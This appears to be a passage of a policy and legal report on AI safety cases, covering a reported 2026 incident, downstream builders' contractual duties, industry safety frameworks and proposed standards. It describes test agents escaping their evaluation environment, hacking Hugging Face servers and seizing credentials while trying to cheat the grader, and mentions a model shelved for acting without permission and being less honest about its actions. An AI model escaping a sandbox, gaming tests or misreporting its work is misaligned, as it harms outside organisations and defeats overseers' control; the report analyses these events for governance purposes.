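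Anthropic's monitoring did find the campaign, which is mildly encouraging because it shows that a plan to correct failures after release can work. But the attackers had already succeeded against some targets. A developer that promised to fix problems within a month could have kept that promise and still acted too late to protect those organisations.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a different limit, because it did not depend on anyone releasing a model. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the activity came mainly from an internal research model that the company had never intended to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had given the models fewer safeguards for the ExploitGym test than it uses for customers.

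The agents left their test environment and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found that the agents' attempts to cheat on the test were a main cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Many agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it, so much of the intrusion did nothing for their scores.

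A safety case for public release, however good, would not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) maintains that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, OpenAI could have had a sound argument for offering Sol to customers and the intrusion would still have happened, because the argument would have relied on safeguards that the test left out. The internal model was not being released, so OpenAI had no occasion to write a deployment case for it.

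Testing a model creates part of the danger. To get its best performance, testers give it tools and remove its safeguards. The further they go, the more harm the model can do if it escapes the test environment. A developer therefore needs to argue that the test is safe before using the results to argue that the release is safe.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have disclosed incidents in which models reached real organisations during evaluations. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they improve, and began rewriting its safety framework, most of which it had drafted in December 2023. Disclosures like these could also help show in court that later harm was foreseeable.

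An internal team at OpenAI noticed part of the problem in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. An agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and the team noticed unauthorised access and messages between agents late that month. But the leaders who handled a security problem in early July did not see the significance of this. They had the affected system rebuilt and restarted the tests, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet. The alert that led OpenAI to the intrusion came on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised access.

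METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page outside analysis of the agents' behaviour, but it contains less about those earlier weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked both organisations to look only at 7 to 13 July. The public account of the missed warnings therefore depends largely on OpenAI's own report, though the company did publish facts that reflect badly on it.

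Barrett and colleagues' hypothetical argument assumed that monitoring would detect every new kind of attack within one day, and they gave that claim the lowest confidence in their table. That claim concerned attacks in the outside world, but OpenAI had trouble with the same step inside its own systems. A safety case for the tests would have had to claim that the agents could not get out, and the observation in late May would have been a defeater for that claim. Writing the claim down would have given the team that noticed the problem an obvious place to report it, though it would not have guaranteed that the right people heard about the problem.

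## Does a safety case bind the businesses and people who use the model?

Once a model is on sale, its safety depends partly on people who did not help write the safety case. Many of them are downstream builders, businesses that build a product on another company's model. A developer might assume in its safety case that every user has proved who they are. If a builder lets people sign up with only an email address, that assumption is false for the builder's product, but the builder may not have broken any promise.

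A safety case is an argument addressed to whoever decides on the release, and by itself it creates no duties for anyone else. Even in offshore regulation, where an operator's description of how it runs the plant becomes law, that description binds the operator and not its customers. A developer that needs something from the businesses or people who use its model has to require it by contract or enforce it with software they cannot switch off. Otherwise, it has to rely on a legislature to impose the duty.

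### Conditions that travel with the product

Railway suppliers have a similar problem, because a company may sell the same signalling equipment to many railways without knowing how each will install it. The European standard EN 50129 (NEN, 2018) requires the supplier to write a safety-related application condition whenever the product alone cannot fully deal with a hazard. The condition states what somebody else must do to keep the equipment safe. It must relate to at least one hazard, identify who has to act, make sense on its own and be clear enough for an auditor to check.

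The customer then has to account for each condition in its own safety case, either by giving evidence that it has met the condition or by passing the condition on to the next user. On the oil platform, the maker of the relief valve might require a test every six months. The platform's owner would add the test to its maintenance schedule and cite the test records in its safety case.

BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), the British version of the standard's new edition, does not list these conditions among its significant changes. The standard is meant to help countries accept each other's approvals of general-purpose equipment, but not of particular installations, so a railway that buys approved equipment must still justify how it uses it.

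Carmakers use a similar method for parts such as microchips. A chipmaker may design a chip before it knows which car the chip will go into, and engineers call such a part a safety element out of context. The chipmaker lists how it expects customers to use the chip, and these expectations are called assumptions of use. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of a safety manual from the chipmaker Microchip, makes the company that builds the chip into a larger system responsible for verifying and fulfilling every assumption.

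A frontier model is also an element out of context, since its developer finishes it before anyone knows whether it will tutor students or repair software. The invented example below shows how an AI developer could fill in the railway standard's template for application conditions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AC-07 |
| Title | Keeping banned users out |
| Origin | Red-team test of account bans |
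| Hazard | A banned user returns under a new name and goes on looking for jailbreaks |
| Receiver | Any business that gives the public access to the model |
| Text | Check each user's identity before giving access, and refuse anyone already banned |
| Verification | Testers try to sign up again after a ban, four times a year, and keep the results |

No AI developer appears to publish a list of this kind. The closest is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which OpenAI says it documents why it considers a model's risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. Those conditions could be used to write a list, but in the framework OpenAI does not assign them to builders or ask builders for evidence.

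Even a good list of conditions would have less force for an AI model than it has on a railway. The railway standard requires a safety case for the larger system, and an independent assessor examines whether the people responsible have followed the standard. Businesses that build on AI models do not normally write safety cases, so they would have no document in which to account for the conditions, and nobody would check whether they had done so.

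The railway method also has drawbacks. *Safety-Related Application Conditions* (Bitsch, Feucht and Gough, 2009) points out that an ambiguous condition can itself create a hazard, because the customer may not take the precaution the supplier intended. A long list of conditions may also be hard to manage, and a frontier model would probably need one because few products are more general. According to NEN, more general products usually need more conditions, because the supplier knows less about how customers will use them.

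NEN therefore advises suppliers to avoid conditions that better design would make unnecessary. An AI developer could follow this advice by running the classifiers itself instead of asking thousands of builders to install them. It would be harder for the developer to take over the identity check in the example, because the builder deals with the users.

Rules like these work only if people follow them. According to Network Rail's summary of an investigation, signalling software on the Cambrian lines in Wales failed to ensure that temporary speed restrictions were displayed correctly. The railway had accepted the software without a safety case for the generic product. The summary concludes that producing one rigorously would probably have exposed the design flaws.

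The standard also covers equipment that arrives without a full safety case, which is the situation most AI builders face. Engineers treat such equipment as a black box. For each dangerous way it could fail, they can show that the failure is not credible, provide a complete safety demonstration, or add something outside the box that forces the system into a safe state in time. A builder without access to the training data or the developer's tests is unlikely to manage either of the first two, but it can still do the third, for example by preventing an agent from making payments without a person's approval.

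The same rules require a plan for dealing with changes to the product, such as disabling automatic updates. Disabling them would be a bad idea for a builder whose supplier relies on retraining its safeguards every day. Safeguards against jailbreaks need the thorough testing that railway engineers do before changing safety software, but also the quick repairs that security software often needs. A builder therefore has to accept frequent updates and check that they have not broken its own protections.

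### What builders agree to

Without application conditions, developers rely on contracts. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, cover businesses that use its models in their own products. OpenAI's Services Agreement is similar, and the table uses the May 2025 version. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, lists a newer version in force since 1 January 2026, so some details may have changed.

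| | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Builder and its users must follow the usage policy | Same, and neither may bypass safety mitigations |
| Checks | Builder must answer reasonable requests to verify its identity and its use of the model | Builder must keep its account information accurate |
| End users | Builder is responsible for all activity under its account | Same, including people who use the model through its product |
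| Cutting off access | Anthropic may suspend the builder if it reasonably believes that the builder or a user is breaking the rules | OpenAI may ask the builder to remove a user, remove the user itself if the builder does not, or suspend the builder for a violation |
| Lawsuits by outsiders | Builder pays if the claim relates to data it supplied or to prohibited use | Builder pays if the claim relates to prohibited use, its content or its product |
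| Other damages | Up to 12 months' fees, excluding indirect losses | Up to 12 months' fees in most cases |

A builder that signs one of these contracts is bound mostly by prohibitions. If it forbids cyberattacks and bans anyone it catches, it has probably complied, even though it may not know that the developer's risk estimate assumed a particular kind of identity check. Anthropic does require builders to warn their users that the model's factual claims may be false. This duty is specific enough for an auditor to check, but it has little to do with catastrophic misuse.

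The version of OpenAI's agreement that the US government approved in April 2026 still makes builders responsible for their end users (OpenAI, 2026). This gives builders a reason to monitor those users, but they must work out how themselves.

Suspension is the most useful remedy because it can stop the harm. OpenAI may suspend a builder without notice when reasonably necessary. But the developer has to discover the breach first, and it may hesitate to cut off a large customer on weak evidence. A safety case depends on the safeguards running all the time, while a contract mainly gives the developer a remedy after it discovers that they aren't.

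The clauses on lawsuits are indemnities, promises to pay another party's costs. Suppose a start-up pays a developer $50,000 a year and someone uses the start-up's product to cause $1 billion of damage, the threshold for severe property losses from a single incident in OpenAI's framework. The cap of 12 months' fees does not apply to indemnities, so on paper the start-up could owe the developer whatever the victims win from the developer. An indemnity is still a poor substitute for a working safeguard, because in practice the start-up would go bankrupt long before paying, and the developer would bear most of the loss unless it had insurance.

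The builder gets less in return. Both developers promise to cover the builder against claims that the model infringes intellectual property, but neither makes a similar promise about injuries. Under Anthropic's terms, the builder does not have to pay to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of the terms or violation of the law. The builder might use this exception if Anthropic had broken a statute on AI safety.

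The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that developers use such contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can hardly test or fix the model. The institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI, but its description fits these indemnities fairly well, especially OpenAI's, which covers any claim related to the builder's product. The contracts only divide the cost of claims between developer and builder. An injured stranger has not signed them and can sue either company.

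One clause in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) does reward builders for keeping safeguards switched on. A builder that disabled, ignored or did not use the relevant safety features loses its protection against intellectual property claims over the model's output. OpenAI could attach the same kind of consequence to bypassing or not using the safeguards that prevent catastrophes. Developers could add such conditions quickly. Anthropic, for example, can change its commercial terms for existing customers on 30 days' notice.

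### The same model in three places

Whether a safeguard argument still holds after release depends on who runs the model. The three claims in Clymer and colleagues' example are about a developer that runs the assistant itself and deals directly with users. The table applies them to three other arrangements.

| Claim | Study app on the developer's interface | Software agent on another company's cloud | Retrained copy of published weights |
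|---|---|---|---|
| C1: only novices on one pathway | Survives unless the app adds dangerous material | Needs new tests with the agent's tools | Needs tests of what retraining could add |
| C2: safeguards keep the risk low | Survives in part, because the builder controls the accounts | Survives only if someone runs equivalent safeguards | Fails |
| C3: safeguards stay in place | Survives for safeguards that the developer runs | Depends on the cloud company | Fails |

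Suppose a company sells an app that sends students' biology questions to the model and displays the answers. The model's developer still runs the model and the classifiers, and can update both every day. As long as the company cannot turn the classifiers off, most of the safeguard argument still applies.

Accounts are the weak point, because the developer may see only one business customer when the app has thousands of students. If the builder doesn't check students' identities, a student it bans can return within minutes. The red team's results included a time penalty for bans, but that penalty would be close to zero for this app.

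In the earlier worked example, safeguards that only doubled the time misuse takes, instead of tripling it, left the uplift at about twice the limit. Weak account checks could cause a shortfall of that size. Attackers can also look for the product with the weakest checks, so a developer cannot rely on the average across builders, even if nearly all of them are careful. The developer could reduce the problem by requiring builders to send, with each request, a code that identifies the user without naming them. It could then trace a suspicious pattern to one student instead of banning the whole app, although it would still count a student with two accounts as two people.

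The app could also undermine C1. If the builder connected the model to a private collection of laboratory protocols, the model might be able to help with a task it had failed in the developer's tests.

Suppose a bank uses an agent to repair its software, and the agent's model runs on a cloud company's computers. The model keeps its refusal training wherever it runs, because that training is part of the weights. Classifiers, account checks and monitoring are separate, so the developer and the cloud company have to agree on who runs them.

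The two companies may also have access to different data. Under the terms Anthropic used for Google's cloud in March 2024, Anthropic received data such as the volume of a customer's use, but not the customer's requests or the model's answers (Anthropic, 2024). With only that information, it could have noticed a surge in use but not a user patiently working out a jailbreak. Those terms are more than two years old and don't show what the companies share now, but they illustrate why a developer's safety case should state which data each company can read.

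A developer may also be unable to withdraw a model that another company provides. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told a British parliamentary committee what they would do if the security services or the AI Security Institute warned them that a model was dangerous. *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, a report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, covers the hearing. Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's policy head for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said the company could pause the model's training or deployment, or decide not to release it, if it controlled the model. Lord Booth Smith, for Anthropic, said it would withdraw a model if the evidence was convincing. Both said their companies cannot always switch off a model that another company provides.

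This matters for C2, which includes a promise to correct any failure within a month, if necessary by withdrawing the assistant. If the developer cannot shut down every copy itself, it needs the cloud company's help to keep that promise. The evidence to the committee does not suggest that cloud companies would refuse, and they would have good reasons to cooperate, but a reviewer would want to see an agreement with a deadline and preferably a record of a rehearsal.

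The agent might also do something nobody asked for, a danger that the example by Clymer and colleagues leaves out. A bank could not assume that a model on another company's computers had the kind of monitoring that OpenAI runs on GPT-6 Astra. It would have to ask, and limit what the agent could access in case the model was not monitored that way.

In the third arrangement, a start-up downloads a developer's published weights and trains the model further on its own data. The weights' only safeguard is refusal training, which further training can remove, sometimes by accident. The developer can't see requests to the retrained model and has no account to ban.

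C2 and C3 therefore fail as soon as the developer publishes the weights. Even if this start-up is careful, others can download the same file. A licence might forbid dangerous uses, but the developer would have to find the copy and its user before enforcing it.

A developer that wants to publish weights needs an inability argument instead, and it must be stronger than the one for a model the developer runs itself. The developer has to show that the model would not be dangerous even after capable people had removed its refusals and trained it on the knowledge it lacked. The margin for improvement has to cover years of such work, since the developer cannot recall the model and write a new safety case when the margin runs out.

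### When a builder becomes a provider

A statute can bind a builder whatever its contract says. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model, normally the company that developed it, must among other duties give builders documentation about the model's capabilities and limitations. This is the nearest legal equivalent to a chipmaker's safety manual. A business that modifies the model can become a provider itself.

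The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use computing power as an indicative test. A business that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Businesses often do not know the original figure, and if they cannot estimate it either, they use a third of a fixed threshold instead. That threshold is 10²⁵ operations for models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk and 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

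For a model whose training took 10²⁶ operations, a company that modifies it becomes a provider if it uses more than about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the start-up removes all the refusals with 10²² operations, a ten-thousandth of the original computing power, it uses about 1/3,300 of that limit. It does not become a provider, even though it has removed the only safeguard that came with the weights. A company that used half the original computing power to teach the model Hungarian law would become a provider.

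The rule is easy to apply, and it spares small businesses from duties designed for the companies that train frontier models. Computing power is also a reasonable guide to whether someone has in effect made a new model, but it is a bad guide to whether they have invalidated the safety case, because removing a protection can take much less work than adding an ability. A better trigger would be whether the modification affects something the original argument relied on. But a builder can apply this test only if the developer has told it what the argument relied on, which again requires something like a list of application conditions.

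The Future of Life Institute would put the responsibility back on the original developer. Its model bill would make a developer strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, for catastrophic harm that its AI model causes. A developer that published weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving any later version for five years after release. Builders and users would be exempt from this liability, and contracts requiring them to indemnify the developer would be void.

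The proposal suits the study app and the agent, since their builders cannot inspect or repair the model. It is less convincing for a start-up that deliberately removes safeguards, because strict liability would fall on the company that installed them rather than on the start-up. The bill, which is so far only a proposal, would leave existing law in place, so a victim could still sue the start-up for negligence.

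### What a developer can do about a user

People who use a chatbot directly also agree to a contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) include its acceptable use policy, and OpenAI forbids its users to bypass protective measures or safety mitigations. Someone planning a biological attack will not care about breaching a contract, and a developer would gain little by suing them. The terms are useful mainly because they entitle the developer to act before anyone has committed a crime. OpenAI warns in its usage policies that people who get around its safeguards may lose access.

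A developer needs a reliable identity check to ban a person rather than just an email address. The check also helps the developer identify whom to report. Under its business agreement, OpenAI may keep abusive content after it suspends or terminates a customer's access, and may share information about that content where reasonably necessary to protect someone from harm, which would allow a report to the police.

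None of these measures stops a first attempt that the developer fails to recognise. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the 2025 espionage campaign, but only after the attackers had breached several organisations. Reporting an attacker may help to catch them, and a court may later have to decide whether their crime relieves the developer of responsibility. In the safety case, the ban counts only for how long it delays the next attempt.

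Ordinary users take on responsibilities too, particularly when they use agents. In November 2026 OpenAI's terms made users responsible for the actions of dots, its always-on agents. Users also had to supervise the agents in a way that suited the task and its possible consequences, which included giving clear instructions, setting limits and reviewing what the agents did.

A safety case for dots should assume that some owners will not be watching, because the appeal of an always-on agent is that it works while its owner does something else. It is still reasonable to ask users to supervise an agent that acts for them, and a user who gives one a bank card should check the statement. But some models are hard to supervise, whatever the terms require. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it went ahead without asking permission and was less honest about what it had done, faults that would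 have made it difficult for a user to oversee.

### Different safeguards for different people

Developers have more control when they choose who gets the model. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, describes an early example in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. Anthropic decided that its Mythos model was too good at hacking for general release. It shared the model's findings through Project Glasswing, an effort to repair flaws in important software. Members included JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft, and Ball notes that these companies seemed to take the danger seriously, though some people doubted that the model was so dangerous.

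Anthropic has since released one model under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, with different safeguards for different people. OpenAI's Daybreak programme similarly gives selected defenders access to cyber abilities that the public version of Astra withholds. This makes sense because the same request can be routine from one person and alarming from another. A bank's security team, for example, needs to know how an attacker would break into its systems.

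Each version needs its own safety case, even if the weights are identical. For the public version, the developer argues that the safeguards delay misuse. For the restricted version, it has to argue that attackers are unlikely to get access at all, which depends on how well it vets organisations and how well they protect their logins. Red-teaming the public version doesn't test either of these.

The worked example gives a sense of how good the vetting has to be. Expected deaths were 19 a year with the protected assistant and 92 with the unprotected one, and the limit allowed a total of 23. Suppose a share *s* of the attackers gets into a restricted version with no safeguards, while the rest use the public one:

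19(1 − s) + 92s ≤ 23

The largest share that satisfies this is about 5.5%, or roughly one attacker in 18. If more got in, the two versions together would exceed the limit, even though the public version alone would not. The real margin could be smaller, because the attackers who get past the vetting are likely to be the persistent ones, who already account for most of the expected deaths. But a restricted version normally keeps some of its safeguards, which could make the margin larger.

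Application conditions are also easiest to introduce with the restricted version, because few organisations receive it, they want access that the developer can withhold, and many already employ security staff who are used to audits. Before giving an organisation access, the developer could ask for evidence of who will use the model, how the organisation protects their logins and how quickly it would notice a stolen one. The developer could then make continued access depend on keeping that evidence up to date.

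## Has industry practice settled on a common standard?

A court deciding how much care a developer should have taken can look at what other developers usually do, though this is only evidence of reasonable care. Most frontier AI developers test for dangerous capabilities and put some safeguards on what they release, but they have not agreed on how much risk is acceptable, who should check their work or when they have to stop. OpenAI came close to admitting this in November 2026, when it said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

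### What the written policies share

Safety frameworks are the easiest practices to compare because companies publish them. In the December 2025 version of its comparison, METR recorded which of nine elements appear in each of twelve frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Some form of accountability | 12 | None |
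| A plan for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for the model's weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| A schedule for tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

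Six companies have all nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, based in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon lacks only the conditions for halting development. The usual practice therefore depends on which companies count as the industry. An injured person's lawyer would compare a developer with these six, while the developer's lawyer might prefer a group that included Cohere and Naver. Even the twelve companies that METR found are only part of the industry. Twenty had promised to publish a framework, and none of the twelve is Chinese.

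The policies have also come to share less as more companies have adopted them. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, all of which used capability thresholds.

On biological weapons, though, some of the leading companies use similar wording. In the versions METR compared, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each set a threshold at serious help for someone with basic technical training. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures added harm against a world without generative AI, which is nearly the same baseline. Meta, by contrast, reserves its highest level for models that would "uniquely enable" an attack, and promises to stop development only if a model reaches that level and Meta cannot reduce the danger. A model that made a known weapon somewhat easier to build could cross OpenAI's threshold but fall well short of Meta's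 highest level.

### How much the companies promise

METR recorded whether each element was present, but not how strong it was. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, tried to measure strength. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, mostly adapted from practices in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. For each of the 780 scores, they quoted the relevant text and explained their reasoning, so companies can dispute individual scores.

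Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice found anywhere among the twelve.

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: the safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
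| Analysis: setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The right-hand column could matter in a negligence suit, because a developer will struggle to call a precaution impractical if a competitor has already committed to it. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow practices from banks and airlines. In analysis, even the best practices combined reach only 39%, so a developer that wanted to do analysis well would find few good examples in its own industry.

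No company scored as much as 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. A safety case has to start from an objective, which these frameworks mostly do not supply. Companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards later instead of naming them in advance, so outsiders can check little until the danger has arrived.

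The two studies reach different results on outside review and on halting development because they measure different things. METR included intentions in its count and found some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve at zero on internal audit, and found that only one company, Anthropic, described in detail an executive responsible for risk. Similarly, METR counted eight frameworks with conditions for halting development. But most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions this important, so a developer that has promised to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. Companies also often leave unclear who makes these decisions.

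Stelling and colleagues therefore conclude that the frameworks are of limited use for holding companies to account. An outsider often cannot predict what a company will do or tell afterward whether it kept its word. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their scoring also involves judgement, and it covers only documents, so a careful company could score badly because it promised little, and a company could score well without doing anything it promised. In a lawsuit, a company's conduct would matter at least as much as its documents.

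### How a shared standard can fall

In February 2026, about two months after the study that ranked its framework first, Anthropic adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped the earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. METR's counts predate the change, so the number of frameworks with conditions for halting development may have fallen from eight to seven.

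The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR compared contains a different exception, which allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI reasons that a rival's unprotected model raises the danger for everyone and limits what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve.

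The reasoning is valid but limited. In the earlier worked example, expected deaths were 13 a year without the assistant and 92 with an unprotected one. Suppose a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. Attackers will use that one, so expected deaths are about 92 whatever the first developer does, and a second unprotected model adds almost none. Nearly any release would pass if it were measured against a world that already contains the rival's model. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival prevents it from dropping its safeguards altogether, but even weak safeguards would keep that promise if the rival had none.

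Several companies with such clauses could also weaken one another's safeguards. Suppose three developers have safeguards that delay an attacker by ten, six and two months. After the third releases a model, the second reduces its delay to three months, and the first then reduces its own to four. Both are still more careful than the rival they were watching, but the industry has ended up close to its weakest member. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned of this kind of collective weakening. They also found revisions that weakened commitments without a clear justification. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision is a sensible update or a retreat if the company publishes no log of its changes.

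Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can also spread safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become more interested in those practices. He has an obvious interest in believing this, and he offers no figures. But the use of outside evaluators does seem to have spread in roughly this way. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, who get access similar to an employee's, and within weeks OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside firms.

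The two companies have also recently stopped or delayed work when their written policies did not require it. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models in September, which it said came at a "real competitive cost". Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei denied that a security incident caused the delay, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A claimant could cite both episodes as proof that stopping is feasible for a developer. They are weaker evidence of a custom, since only two companies were involved and each decided for itself when to start again.

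Anthropic's plans also fall short of what it thinks the law should require. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. A company worried about falling behind has a reason to take fewer precautions on its own than it would if every developer had to take them, so usual practice may understate what developers consider prudent.

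### Attempts to write a standard down

Since July 2026 companies have put forward several plans for a common standard. None of them had produced binding rules by early December.

| Plan | Date | Companies behind it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis's standards body | July | Google DeepMind, with support from the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | Overtaken by a plan without government oversight |
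| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | September | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Apparently not yet launched |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Signed, but voluntary |
| Paris call for AI safety and security | November | Ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere | Signed, with enforcement unclear |
| Limits on superintelligence | November | OpenAI | A proposal |

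Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind and now its chair, proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and which polices them under government oversight. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a scheme in which developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Independent experts would hold a majority on the board. Amodei agreed with the direction but preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. Hassabis did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers such as DeepSeek to take part.

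Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are setting up an AI standards body without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the largest AI companies were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that it was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration.

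According to Stan, the new body would write common rules for pre-release tests and incident reports, and decide how outside auditors earn certification. It might also work out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, which would address much of what SaferAI criticised. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report, lists undecided questions, including who could join and whether the body would run tests itself. The planners did not expect the first round to cover Meta or many developers of open models, and some people in the industry feared it would become a barrier to competitors. The three companies had not said what the body could do to a member that broke the rules.

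The White House Accord has wider support but less detail. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September. Each company agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of its models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. If the signatories do this, they will fill some of the governance gaps that Stelling and colleagues found. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or testing method.

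A more serious limitation is the scope of the audit. In the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". On the oil platform, the auditor would confirm that the relief valve opens at the pressure stamped on it, but would not have to check whether the valve was large enough for the pump. An AI company could pass such an audit without a safety case, even if its safeguards were weak, as long as they worked as designed.

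Amodei writes that the accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. This reading is generous, because the quoted text does not mention employee-like access. OpenAI and Anthropic have given outsiders more access since September. A court would want similar evidence from Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI before calling such access industry practice.

Ten companies and six countries signed the Paris call. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, follow common technical standards and shut systems down when something goes wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta had not signed. Of the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic support the Paris call, the accord and the planned authority, so the case that a shared practice exists is strongest for those two.

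King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December. They would have AI developers and the businesses that use their models share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The principles have industry backing but are not meant to shape future regulation. The word "proportionate" leaves room for a developer and a downstream builder to disagree about who should have checked a user's identity.

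OpenAI's proposal is the closest of these to a safety case. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. For the first limit, the developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model does.

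To decide when a model has reached a limit, OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually came next, then

Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose the model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, and the perplexity is 4, as if each word had been one of four equally likely choices. A better model has a lower perplexity.

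A single perplexity score would be easier to compare than a dozen differently worded thresholds, and OpenAI has begun publishing its scores. But perplexity depends on the test text and on how each model divides text into pieces. Developers would have to agree on a way to make the scores comparable and keep the test text out of their training data. Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea". Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

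Perplexity also measures general ability, which is only part of what makes a model dangerous. GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have met a limit on perplexity alone, but OpenAI held it back because of how it behaved.

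## Which laws turn a company's own safety argument into an obligation?

Several statutes can force a developer to act, mostly by requiring it to follow a safety document that it wrote itself, while none of the industry's plans for a common standard is binding yet. British offshore law has required companies to follow their own safety documents for decades, so it is a useful benchmark for how far the AI laws go.

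### A safety case that binds

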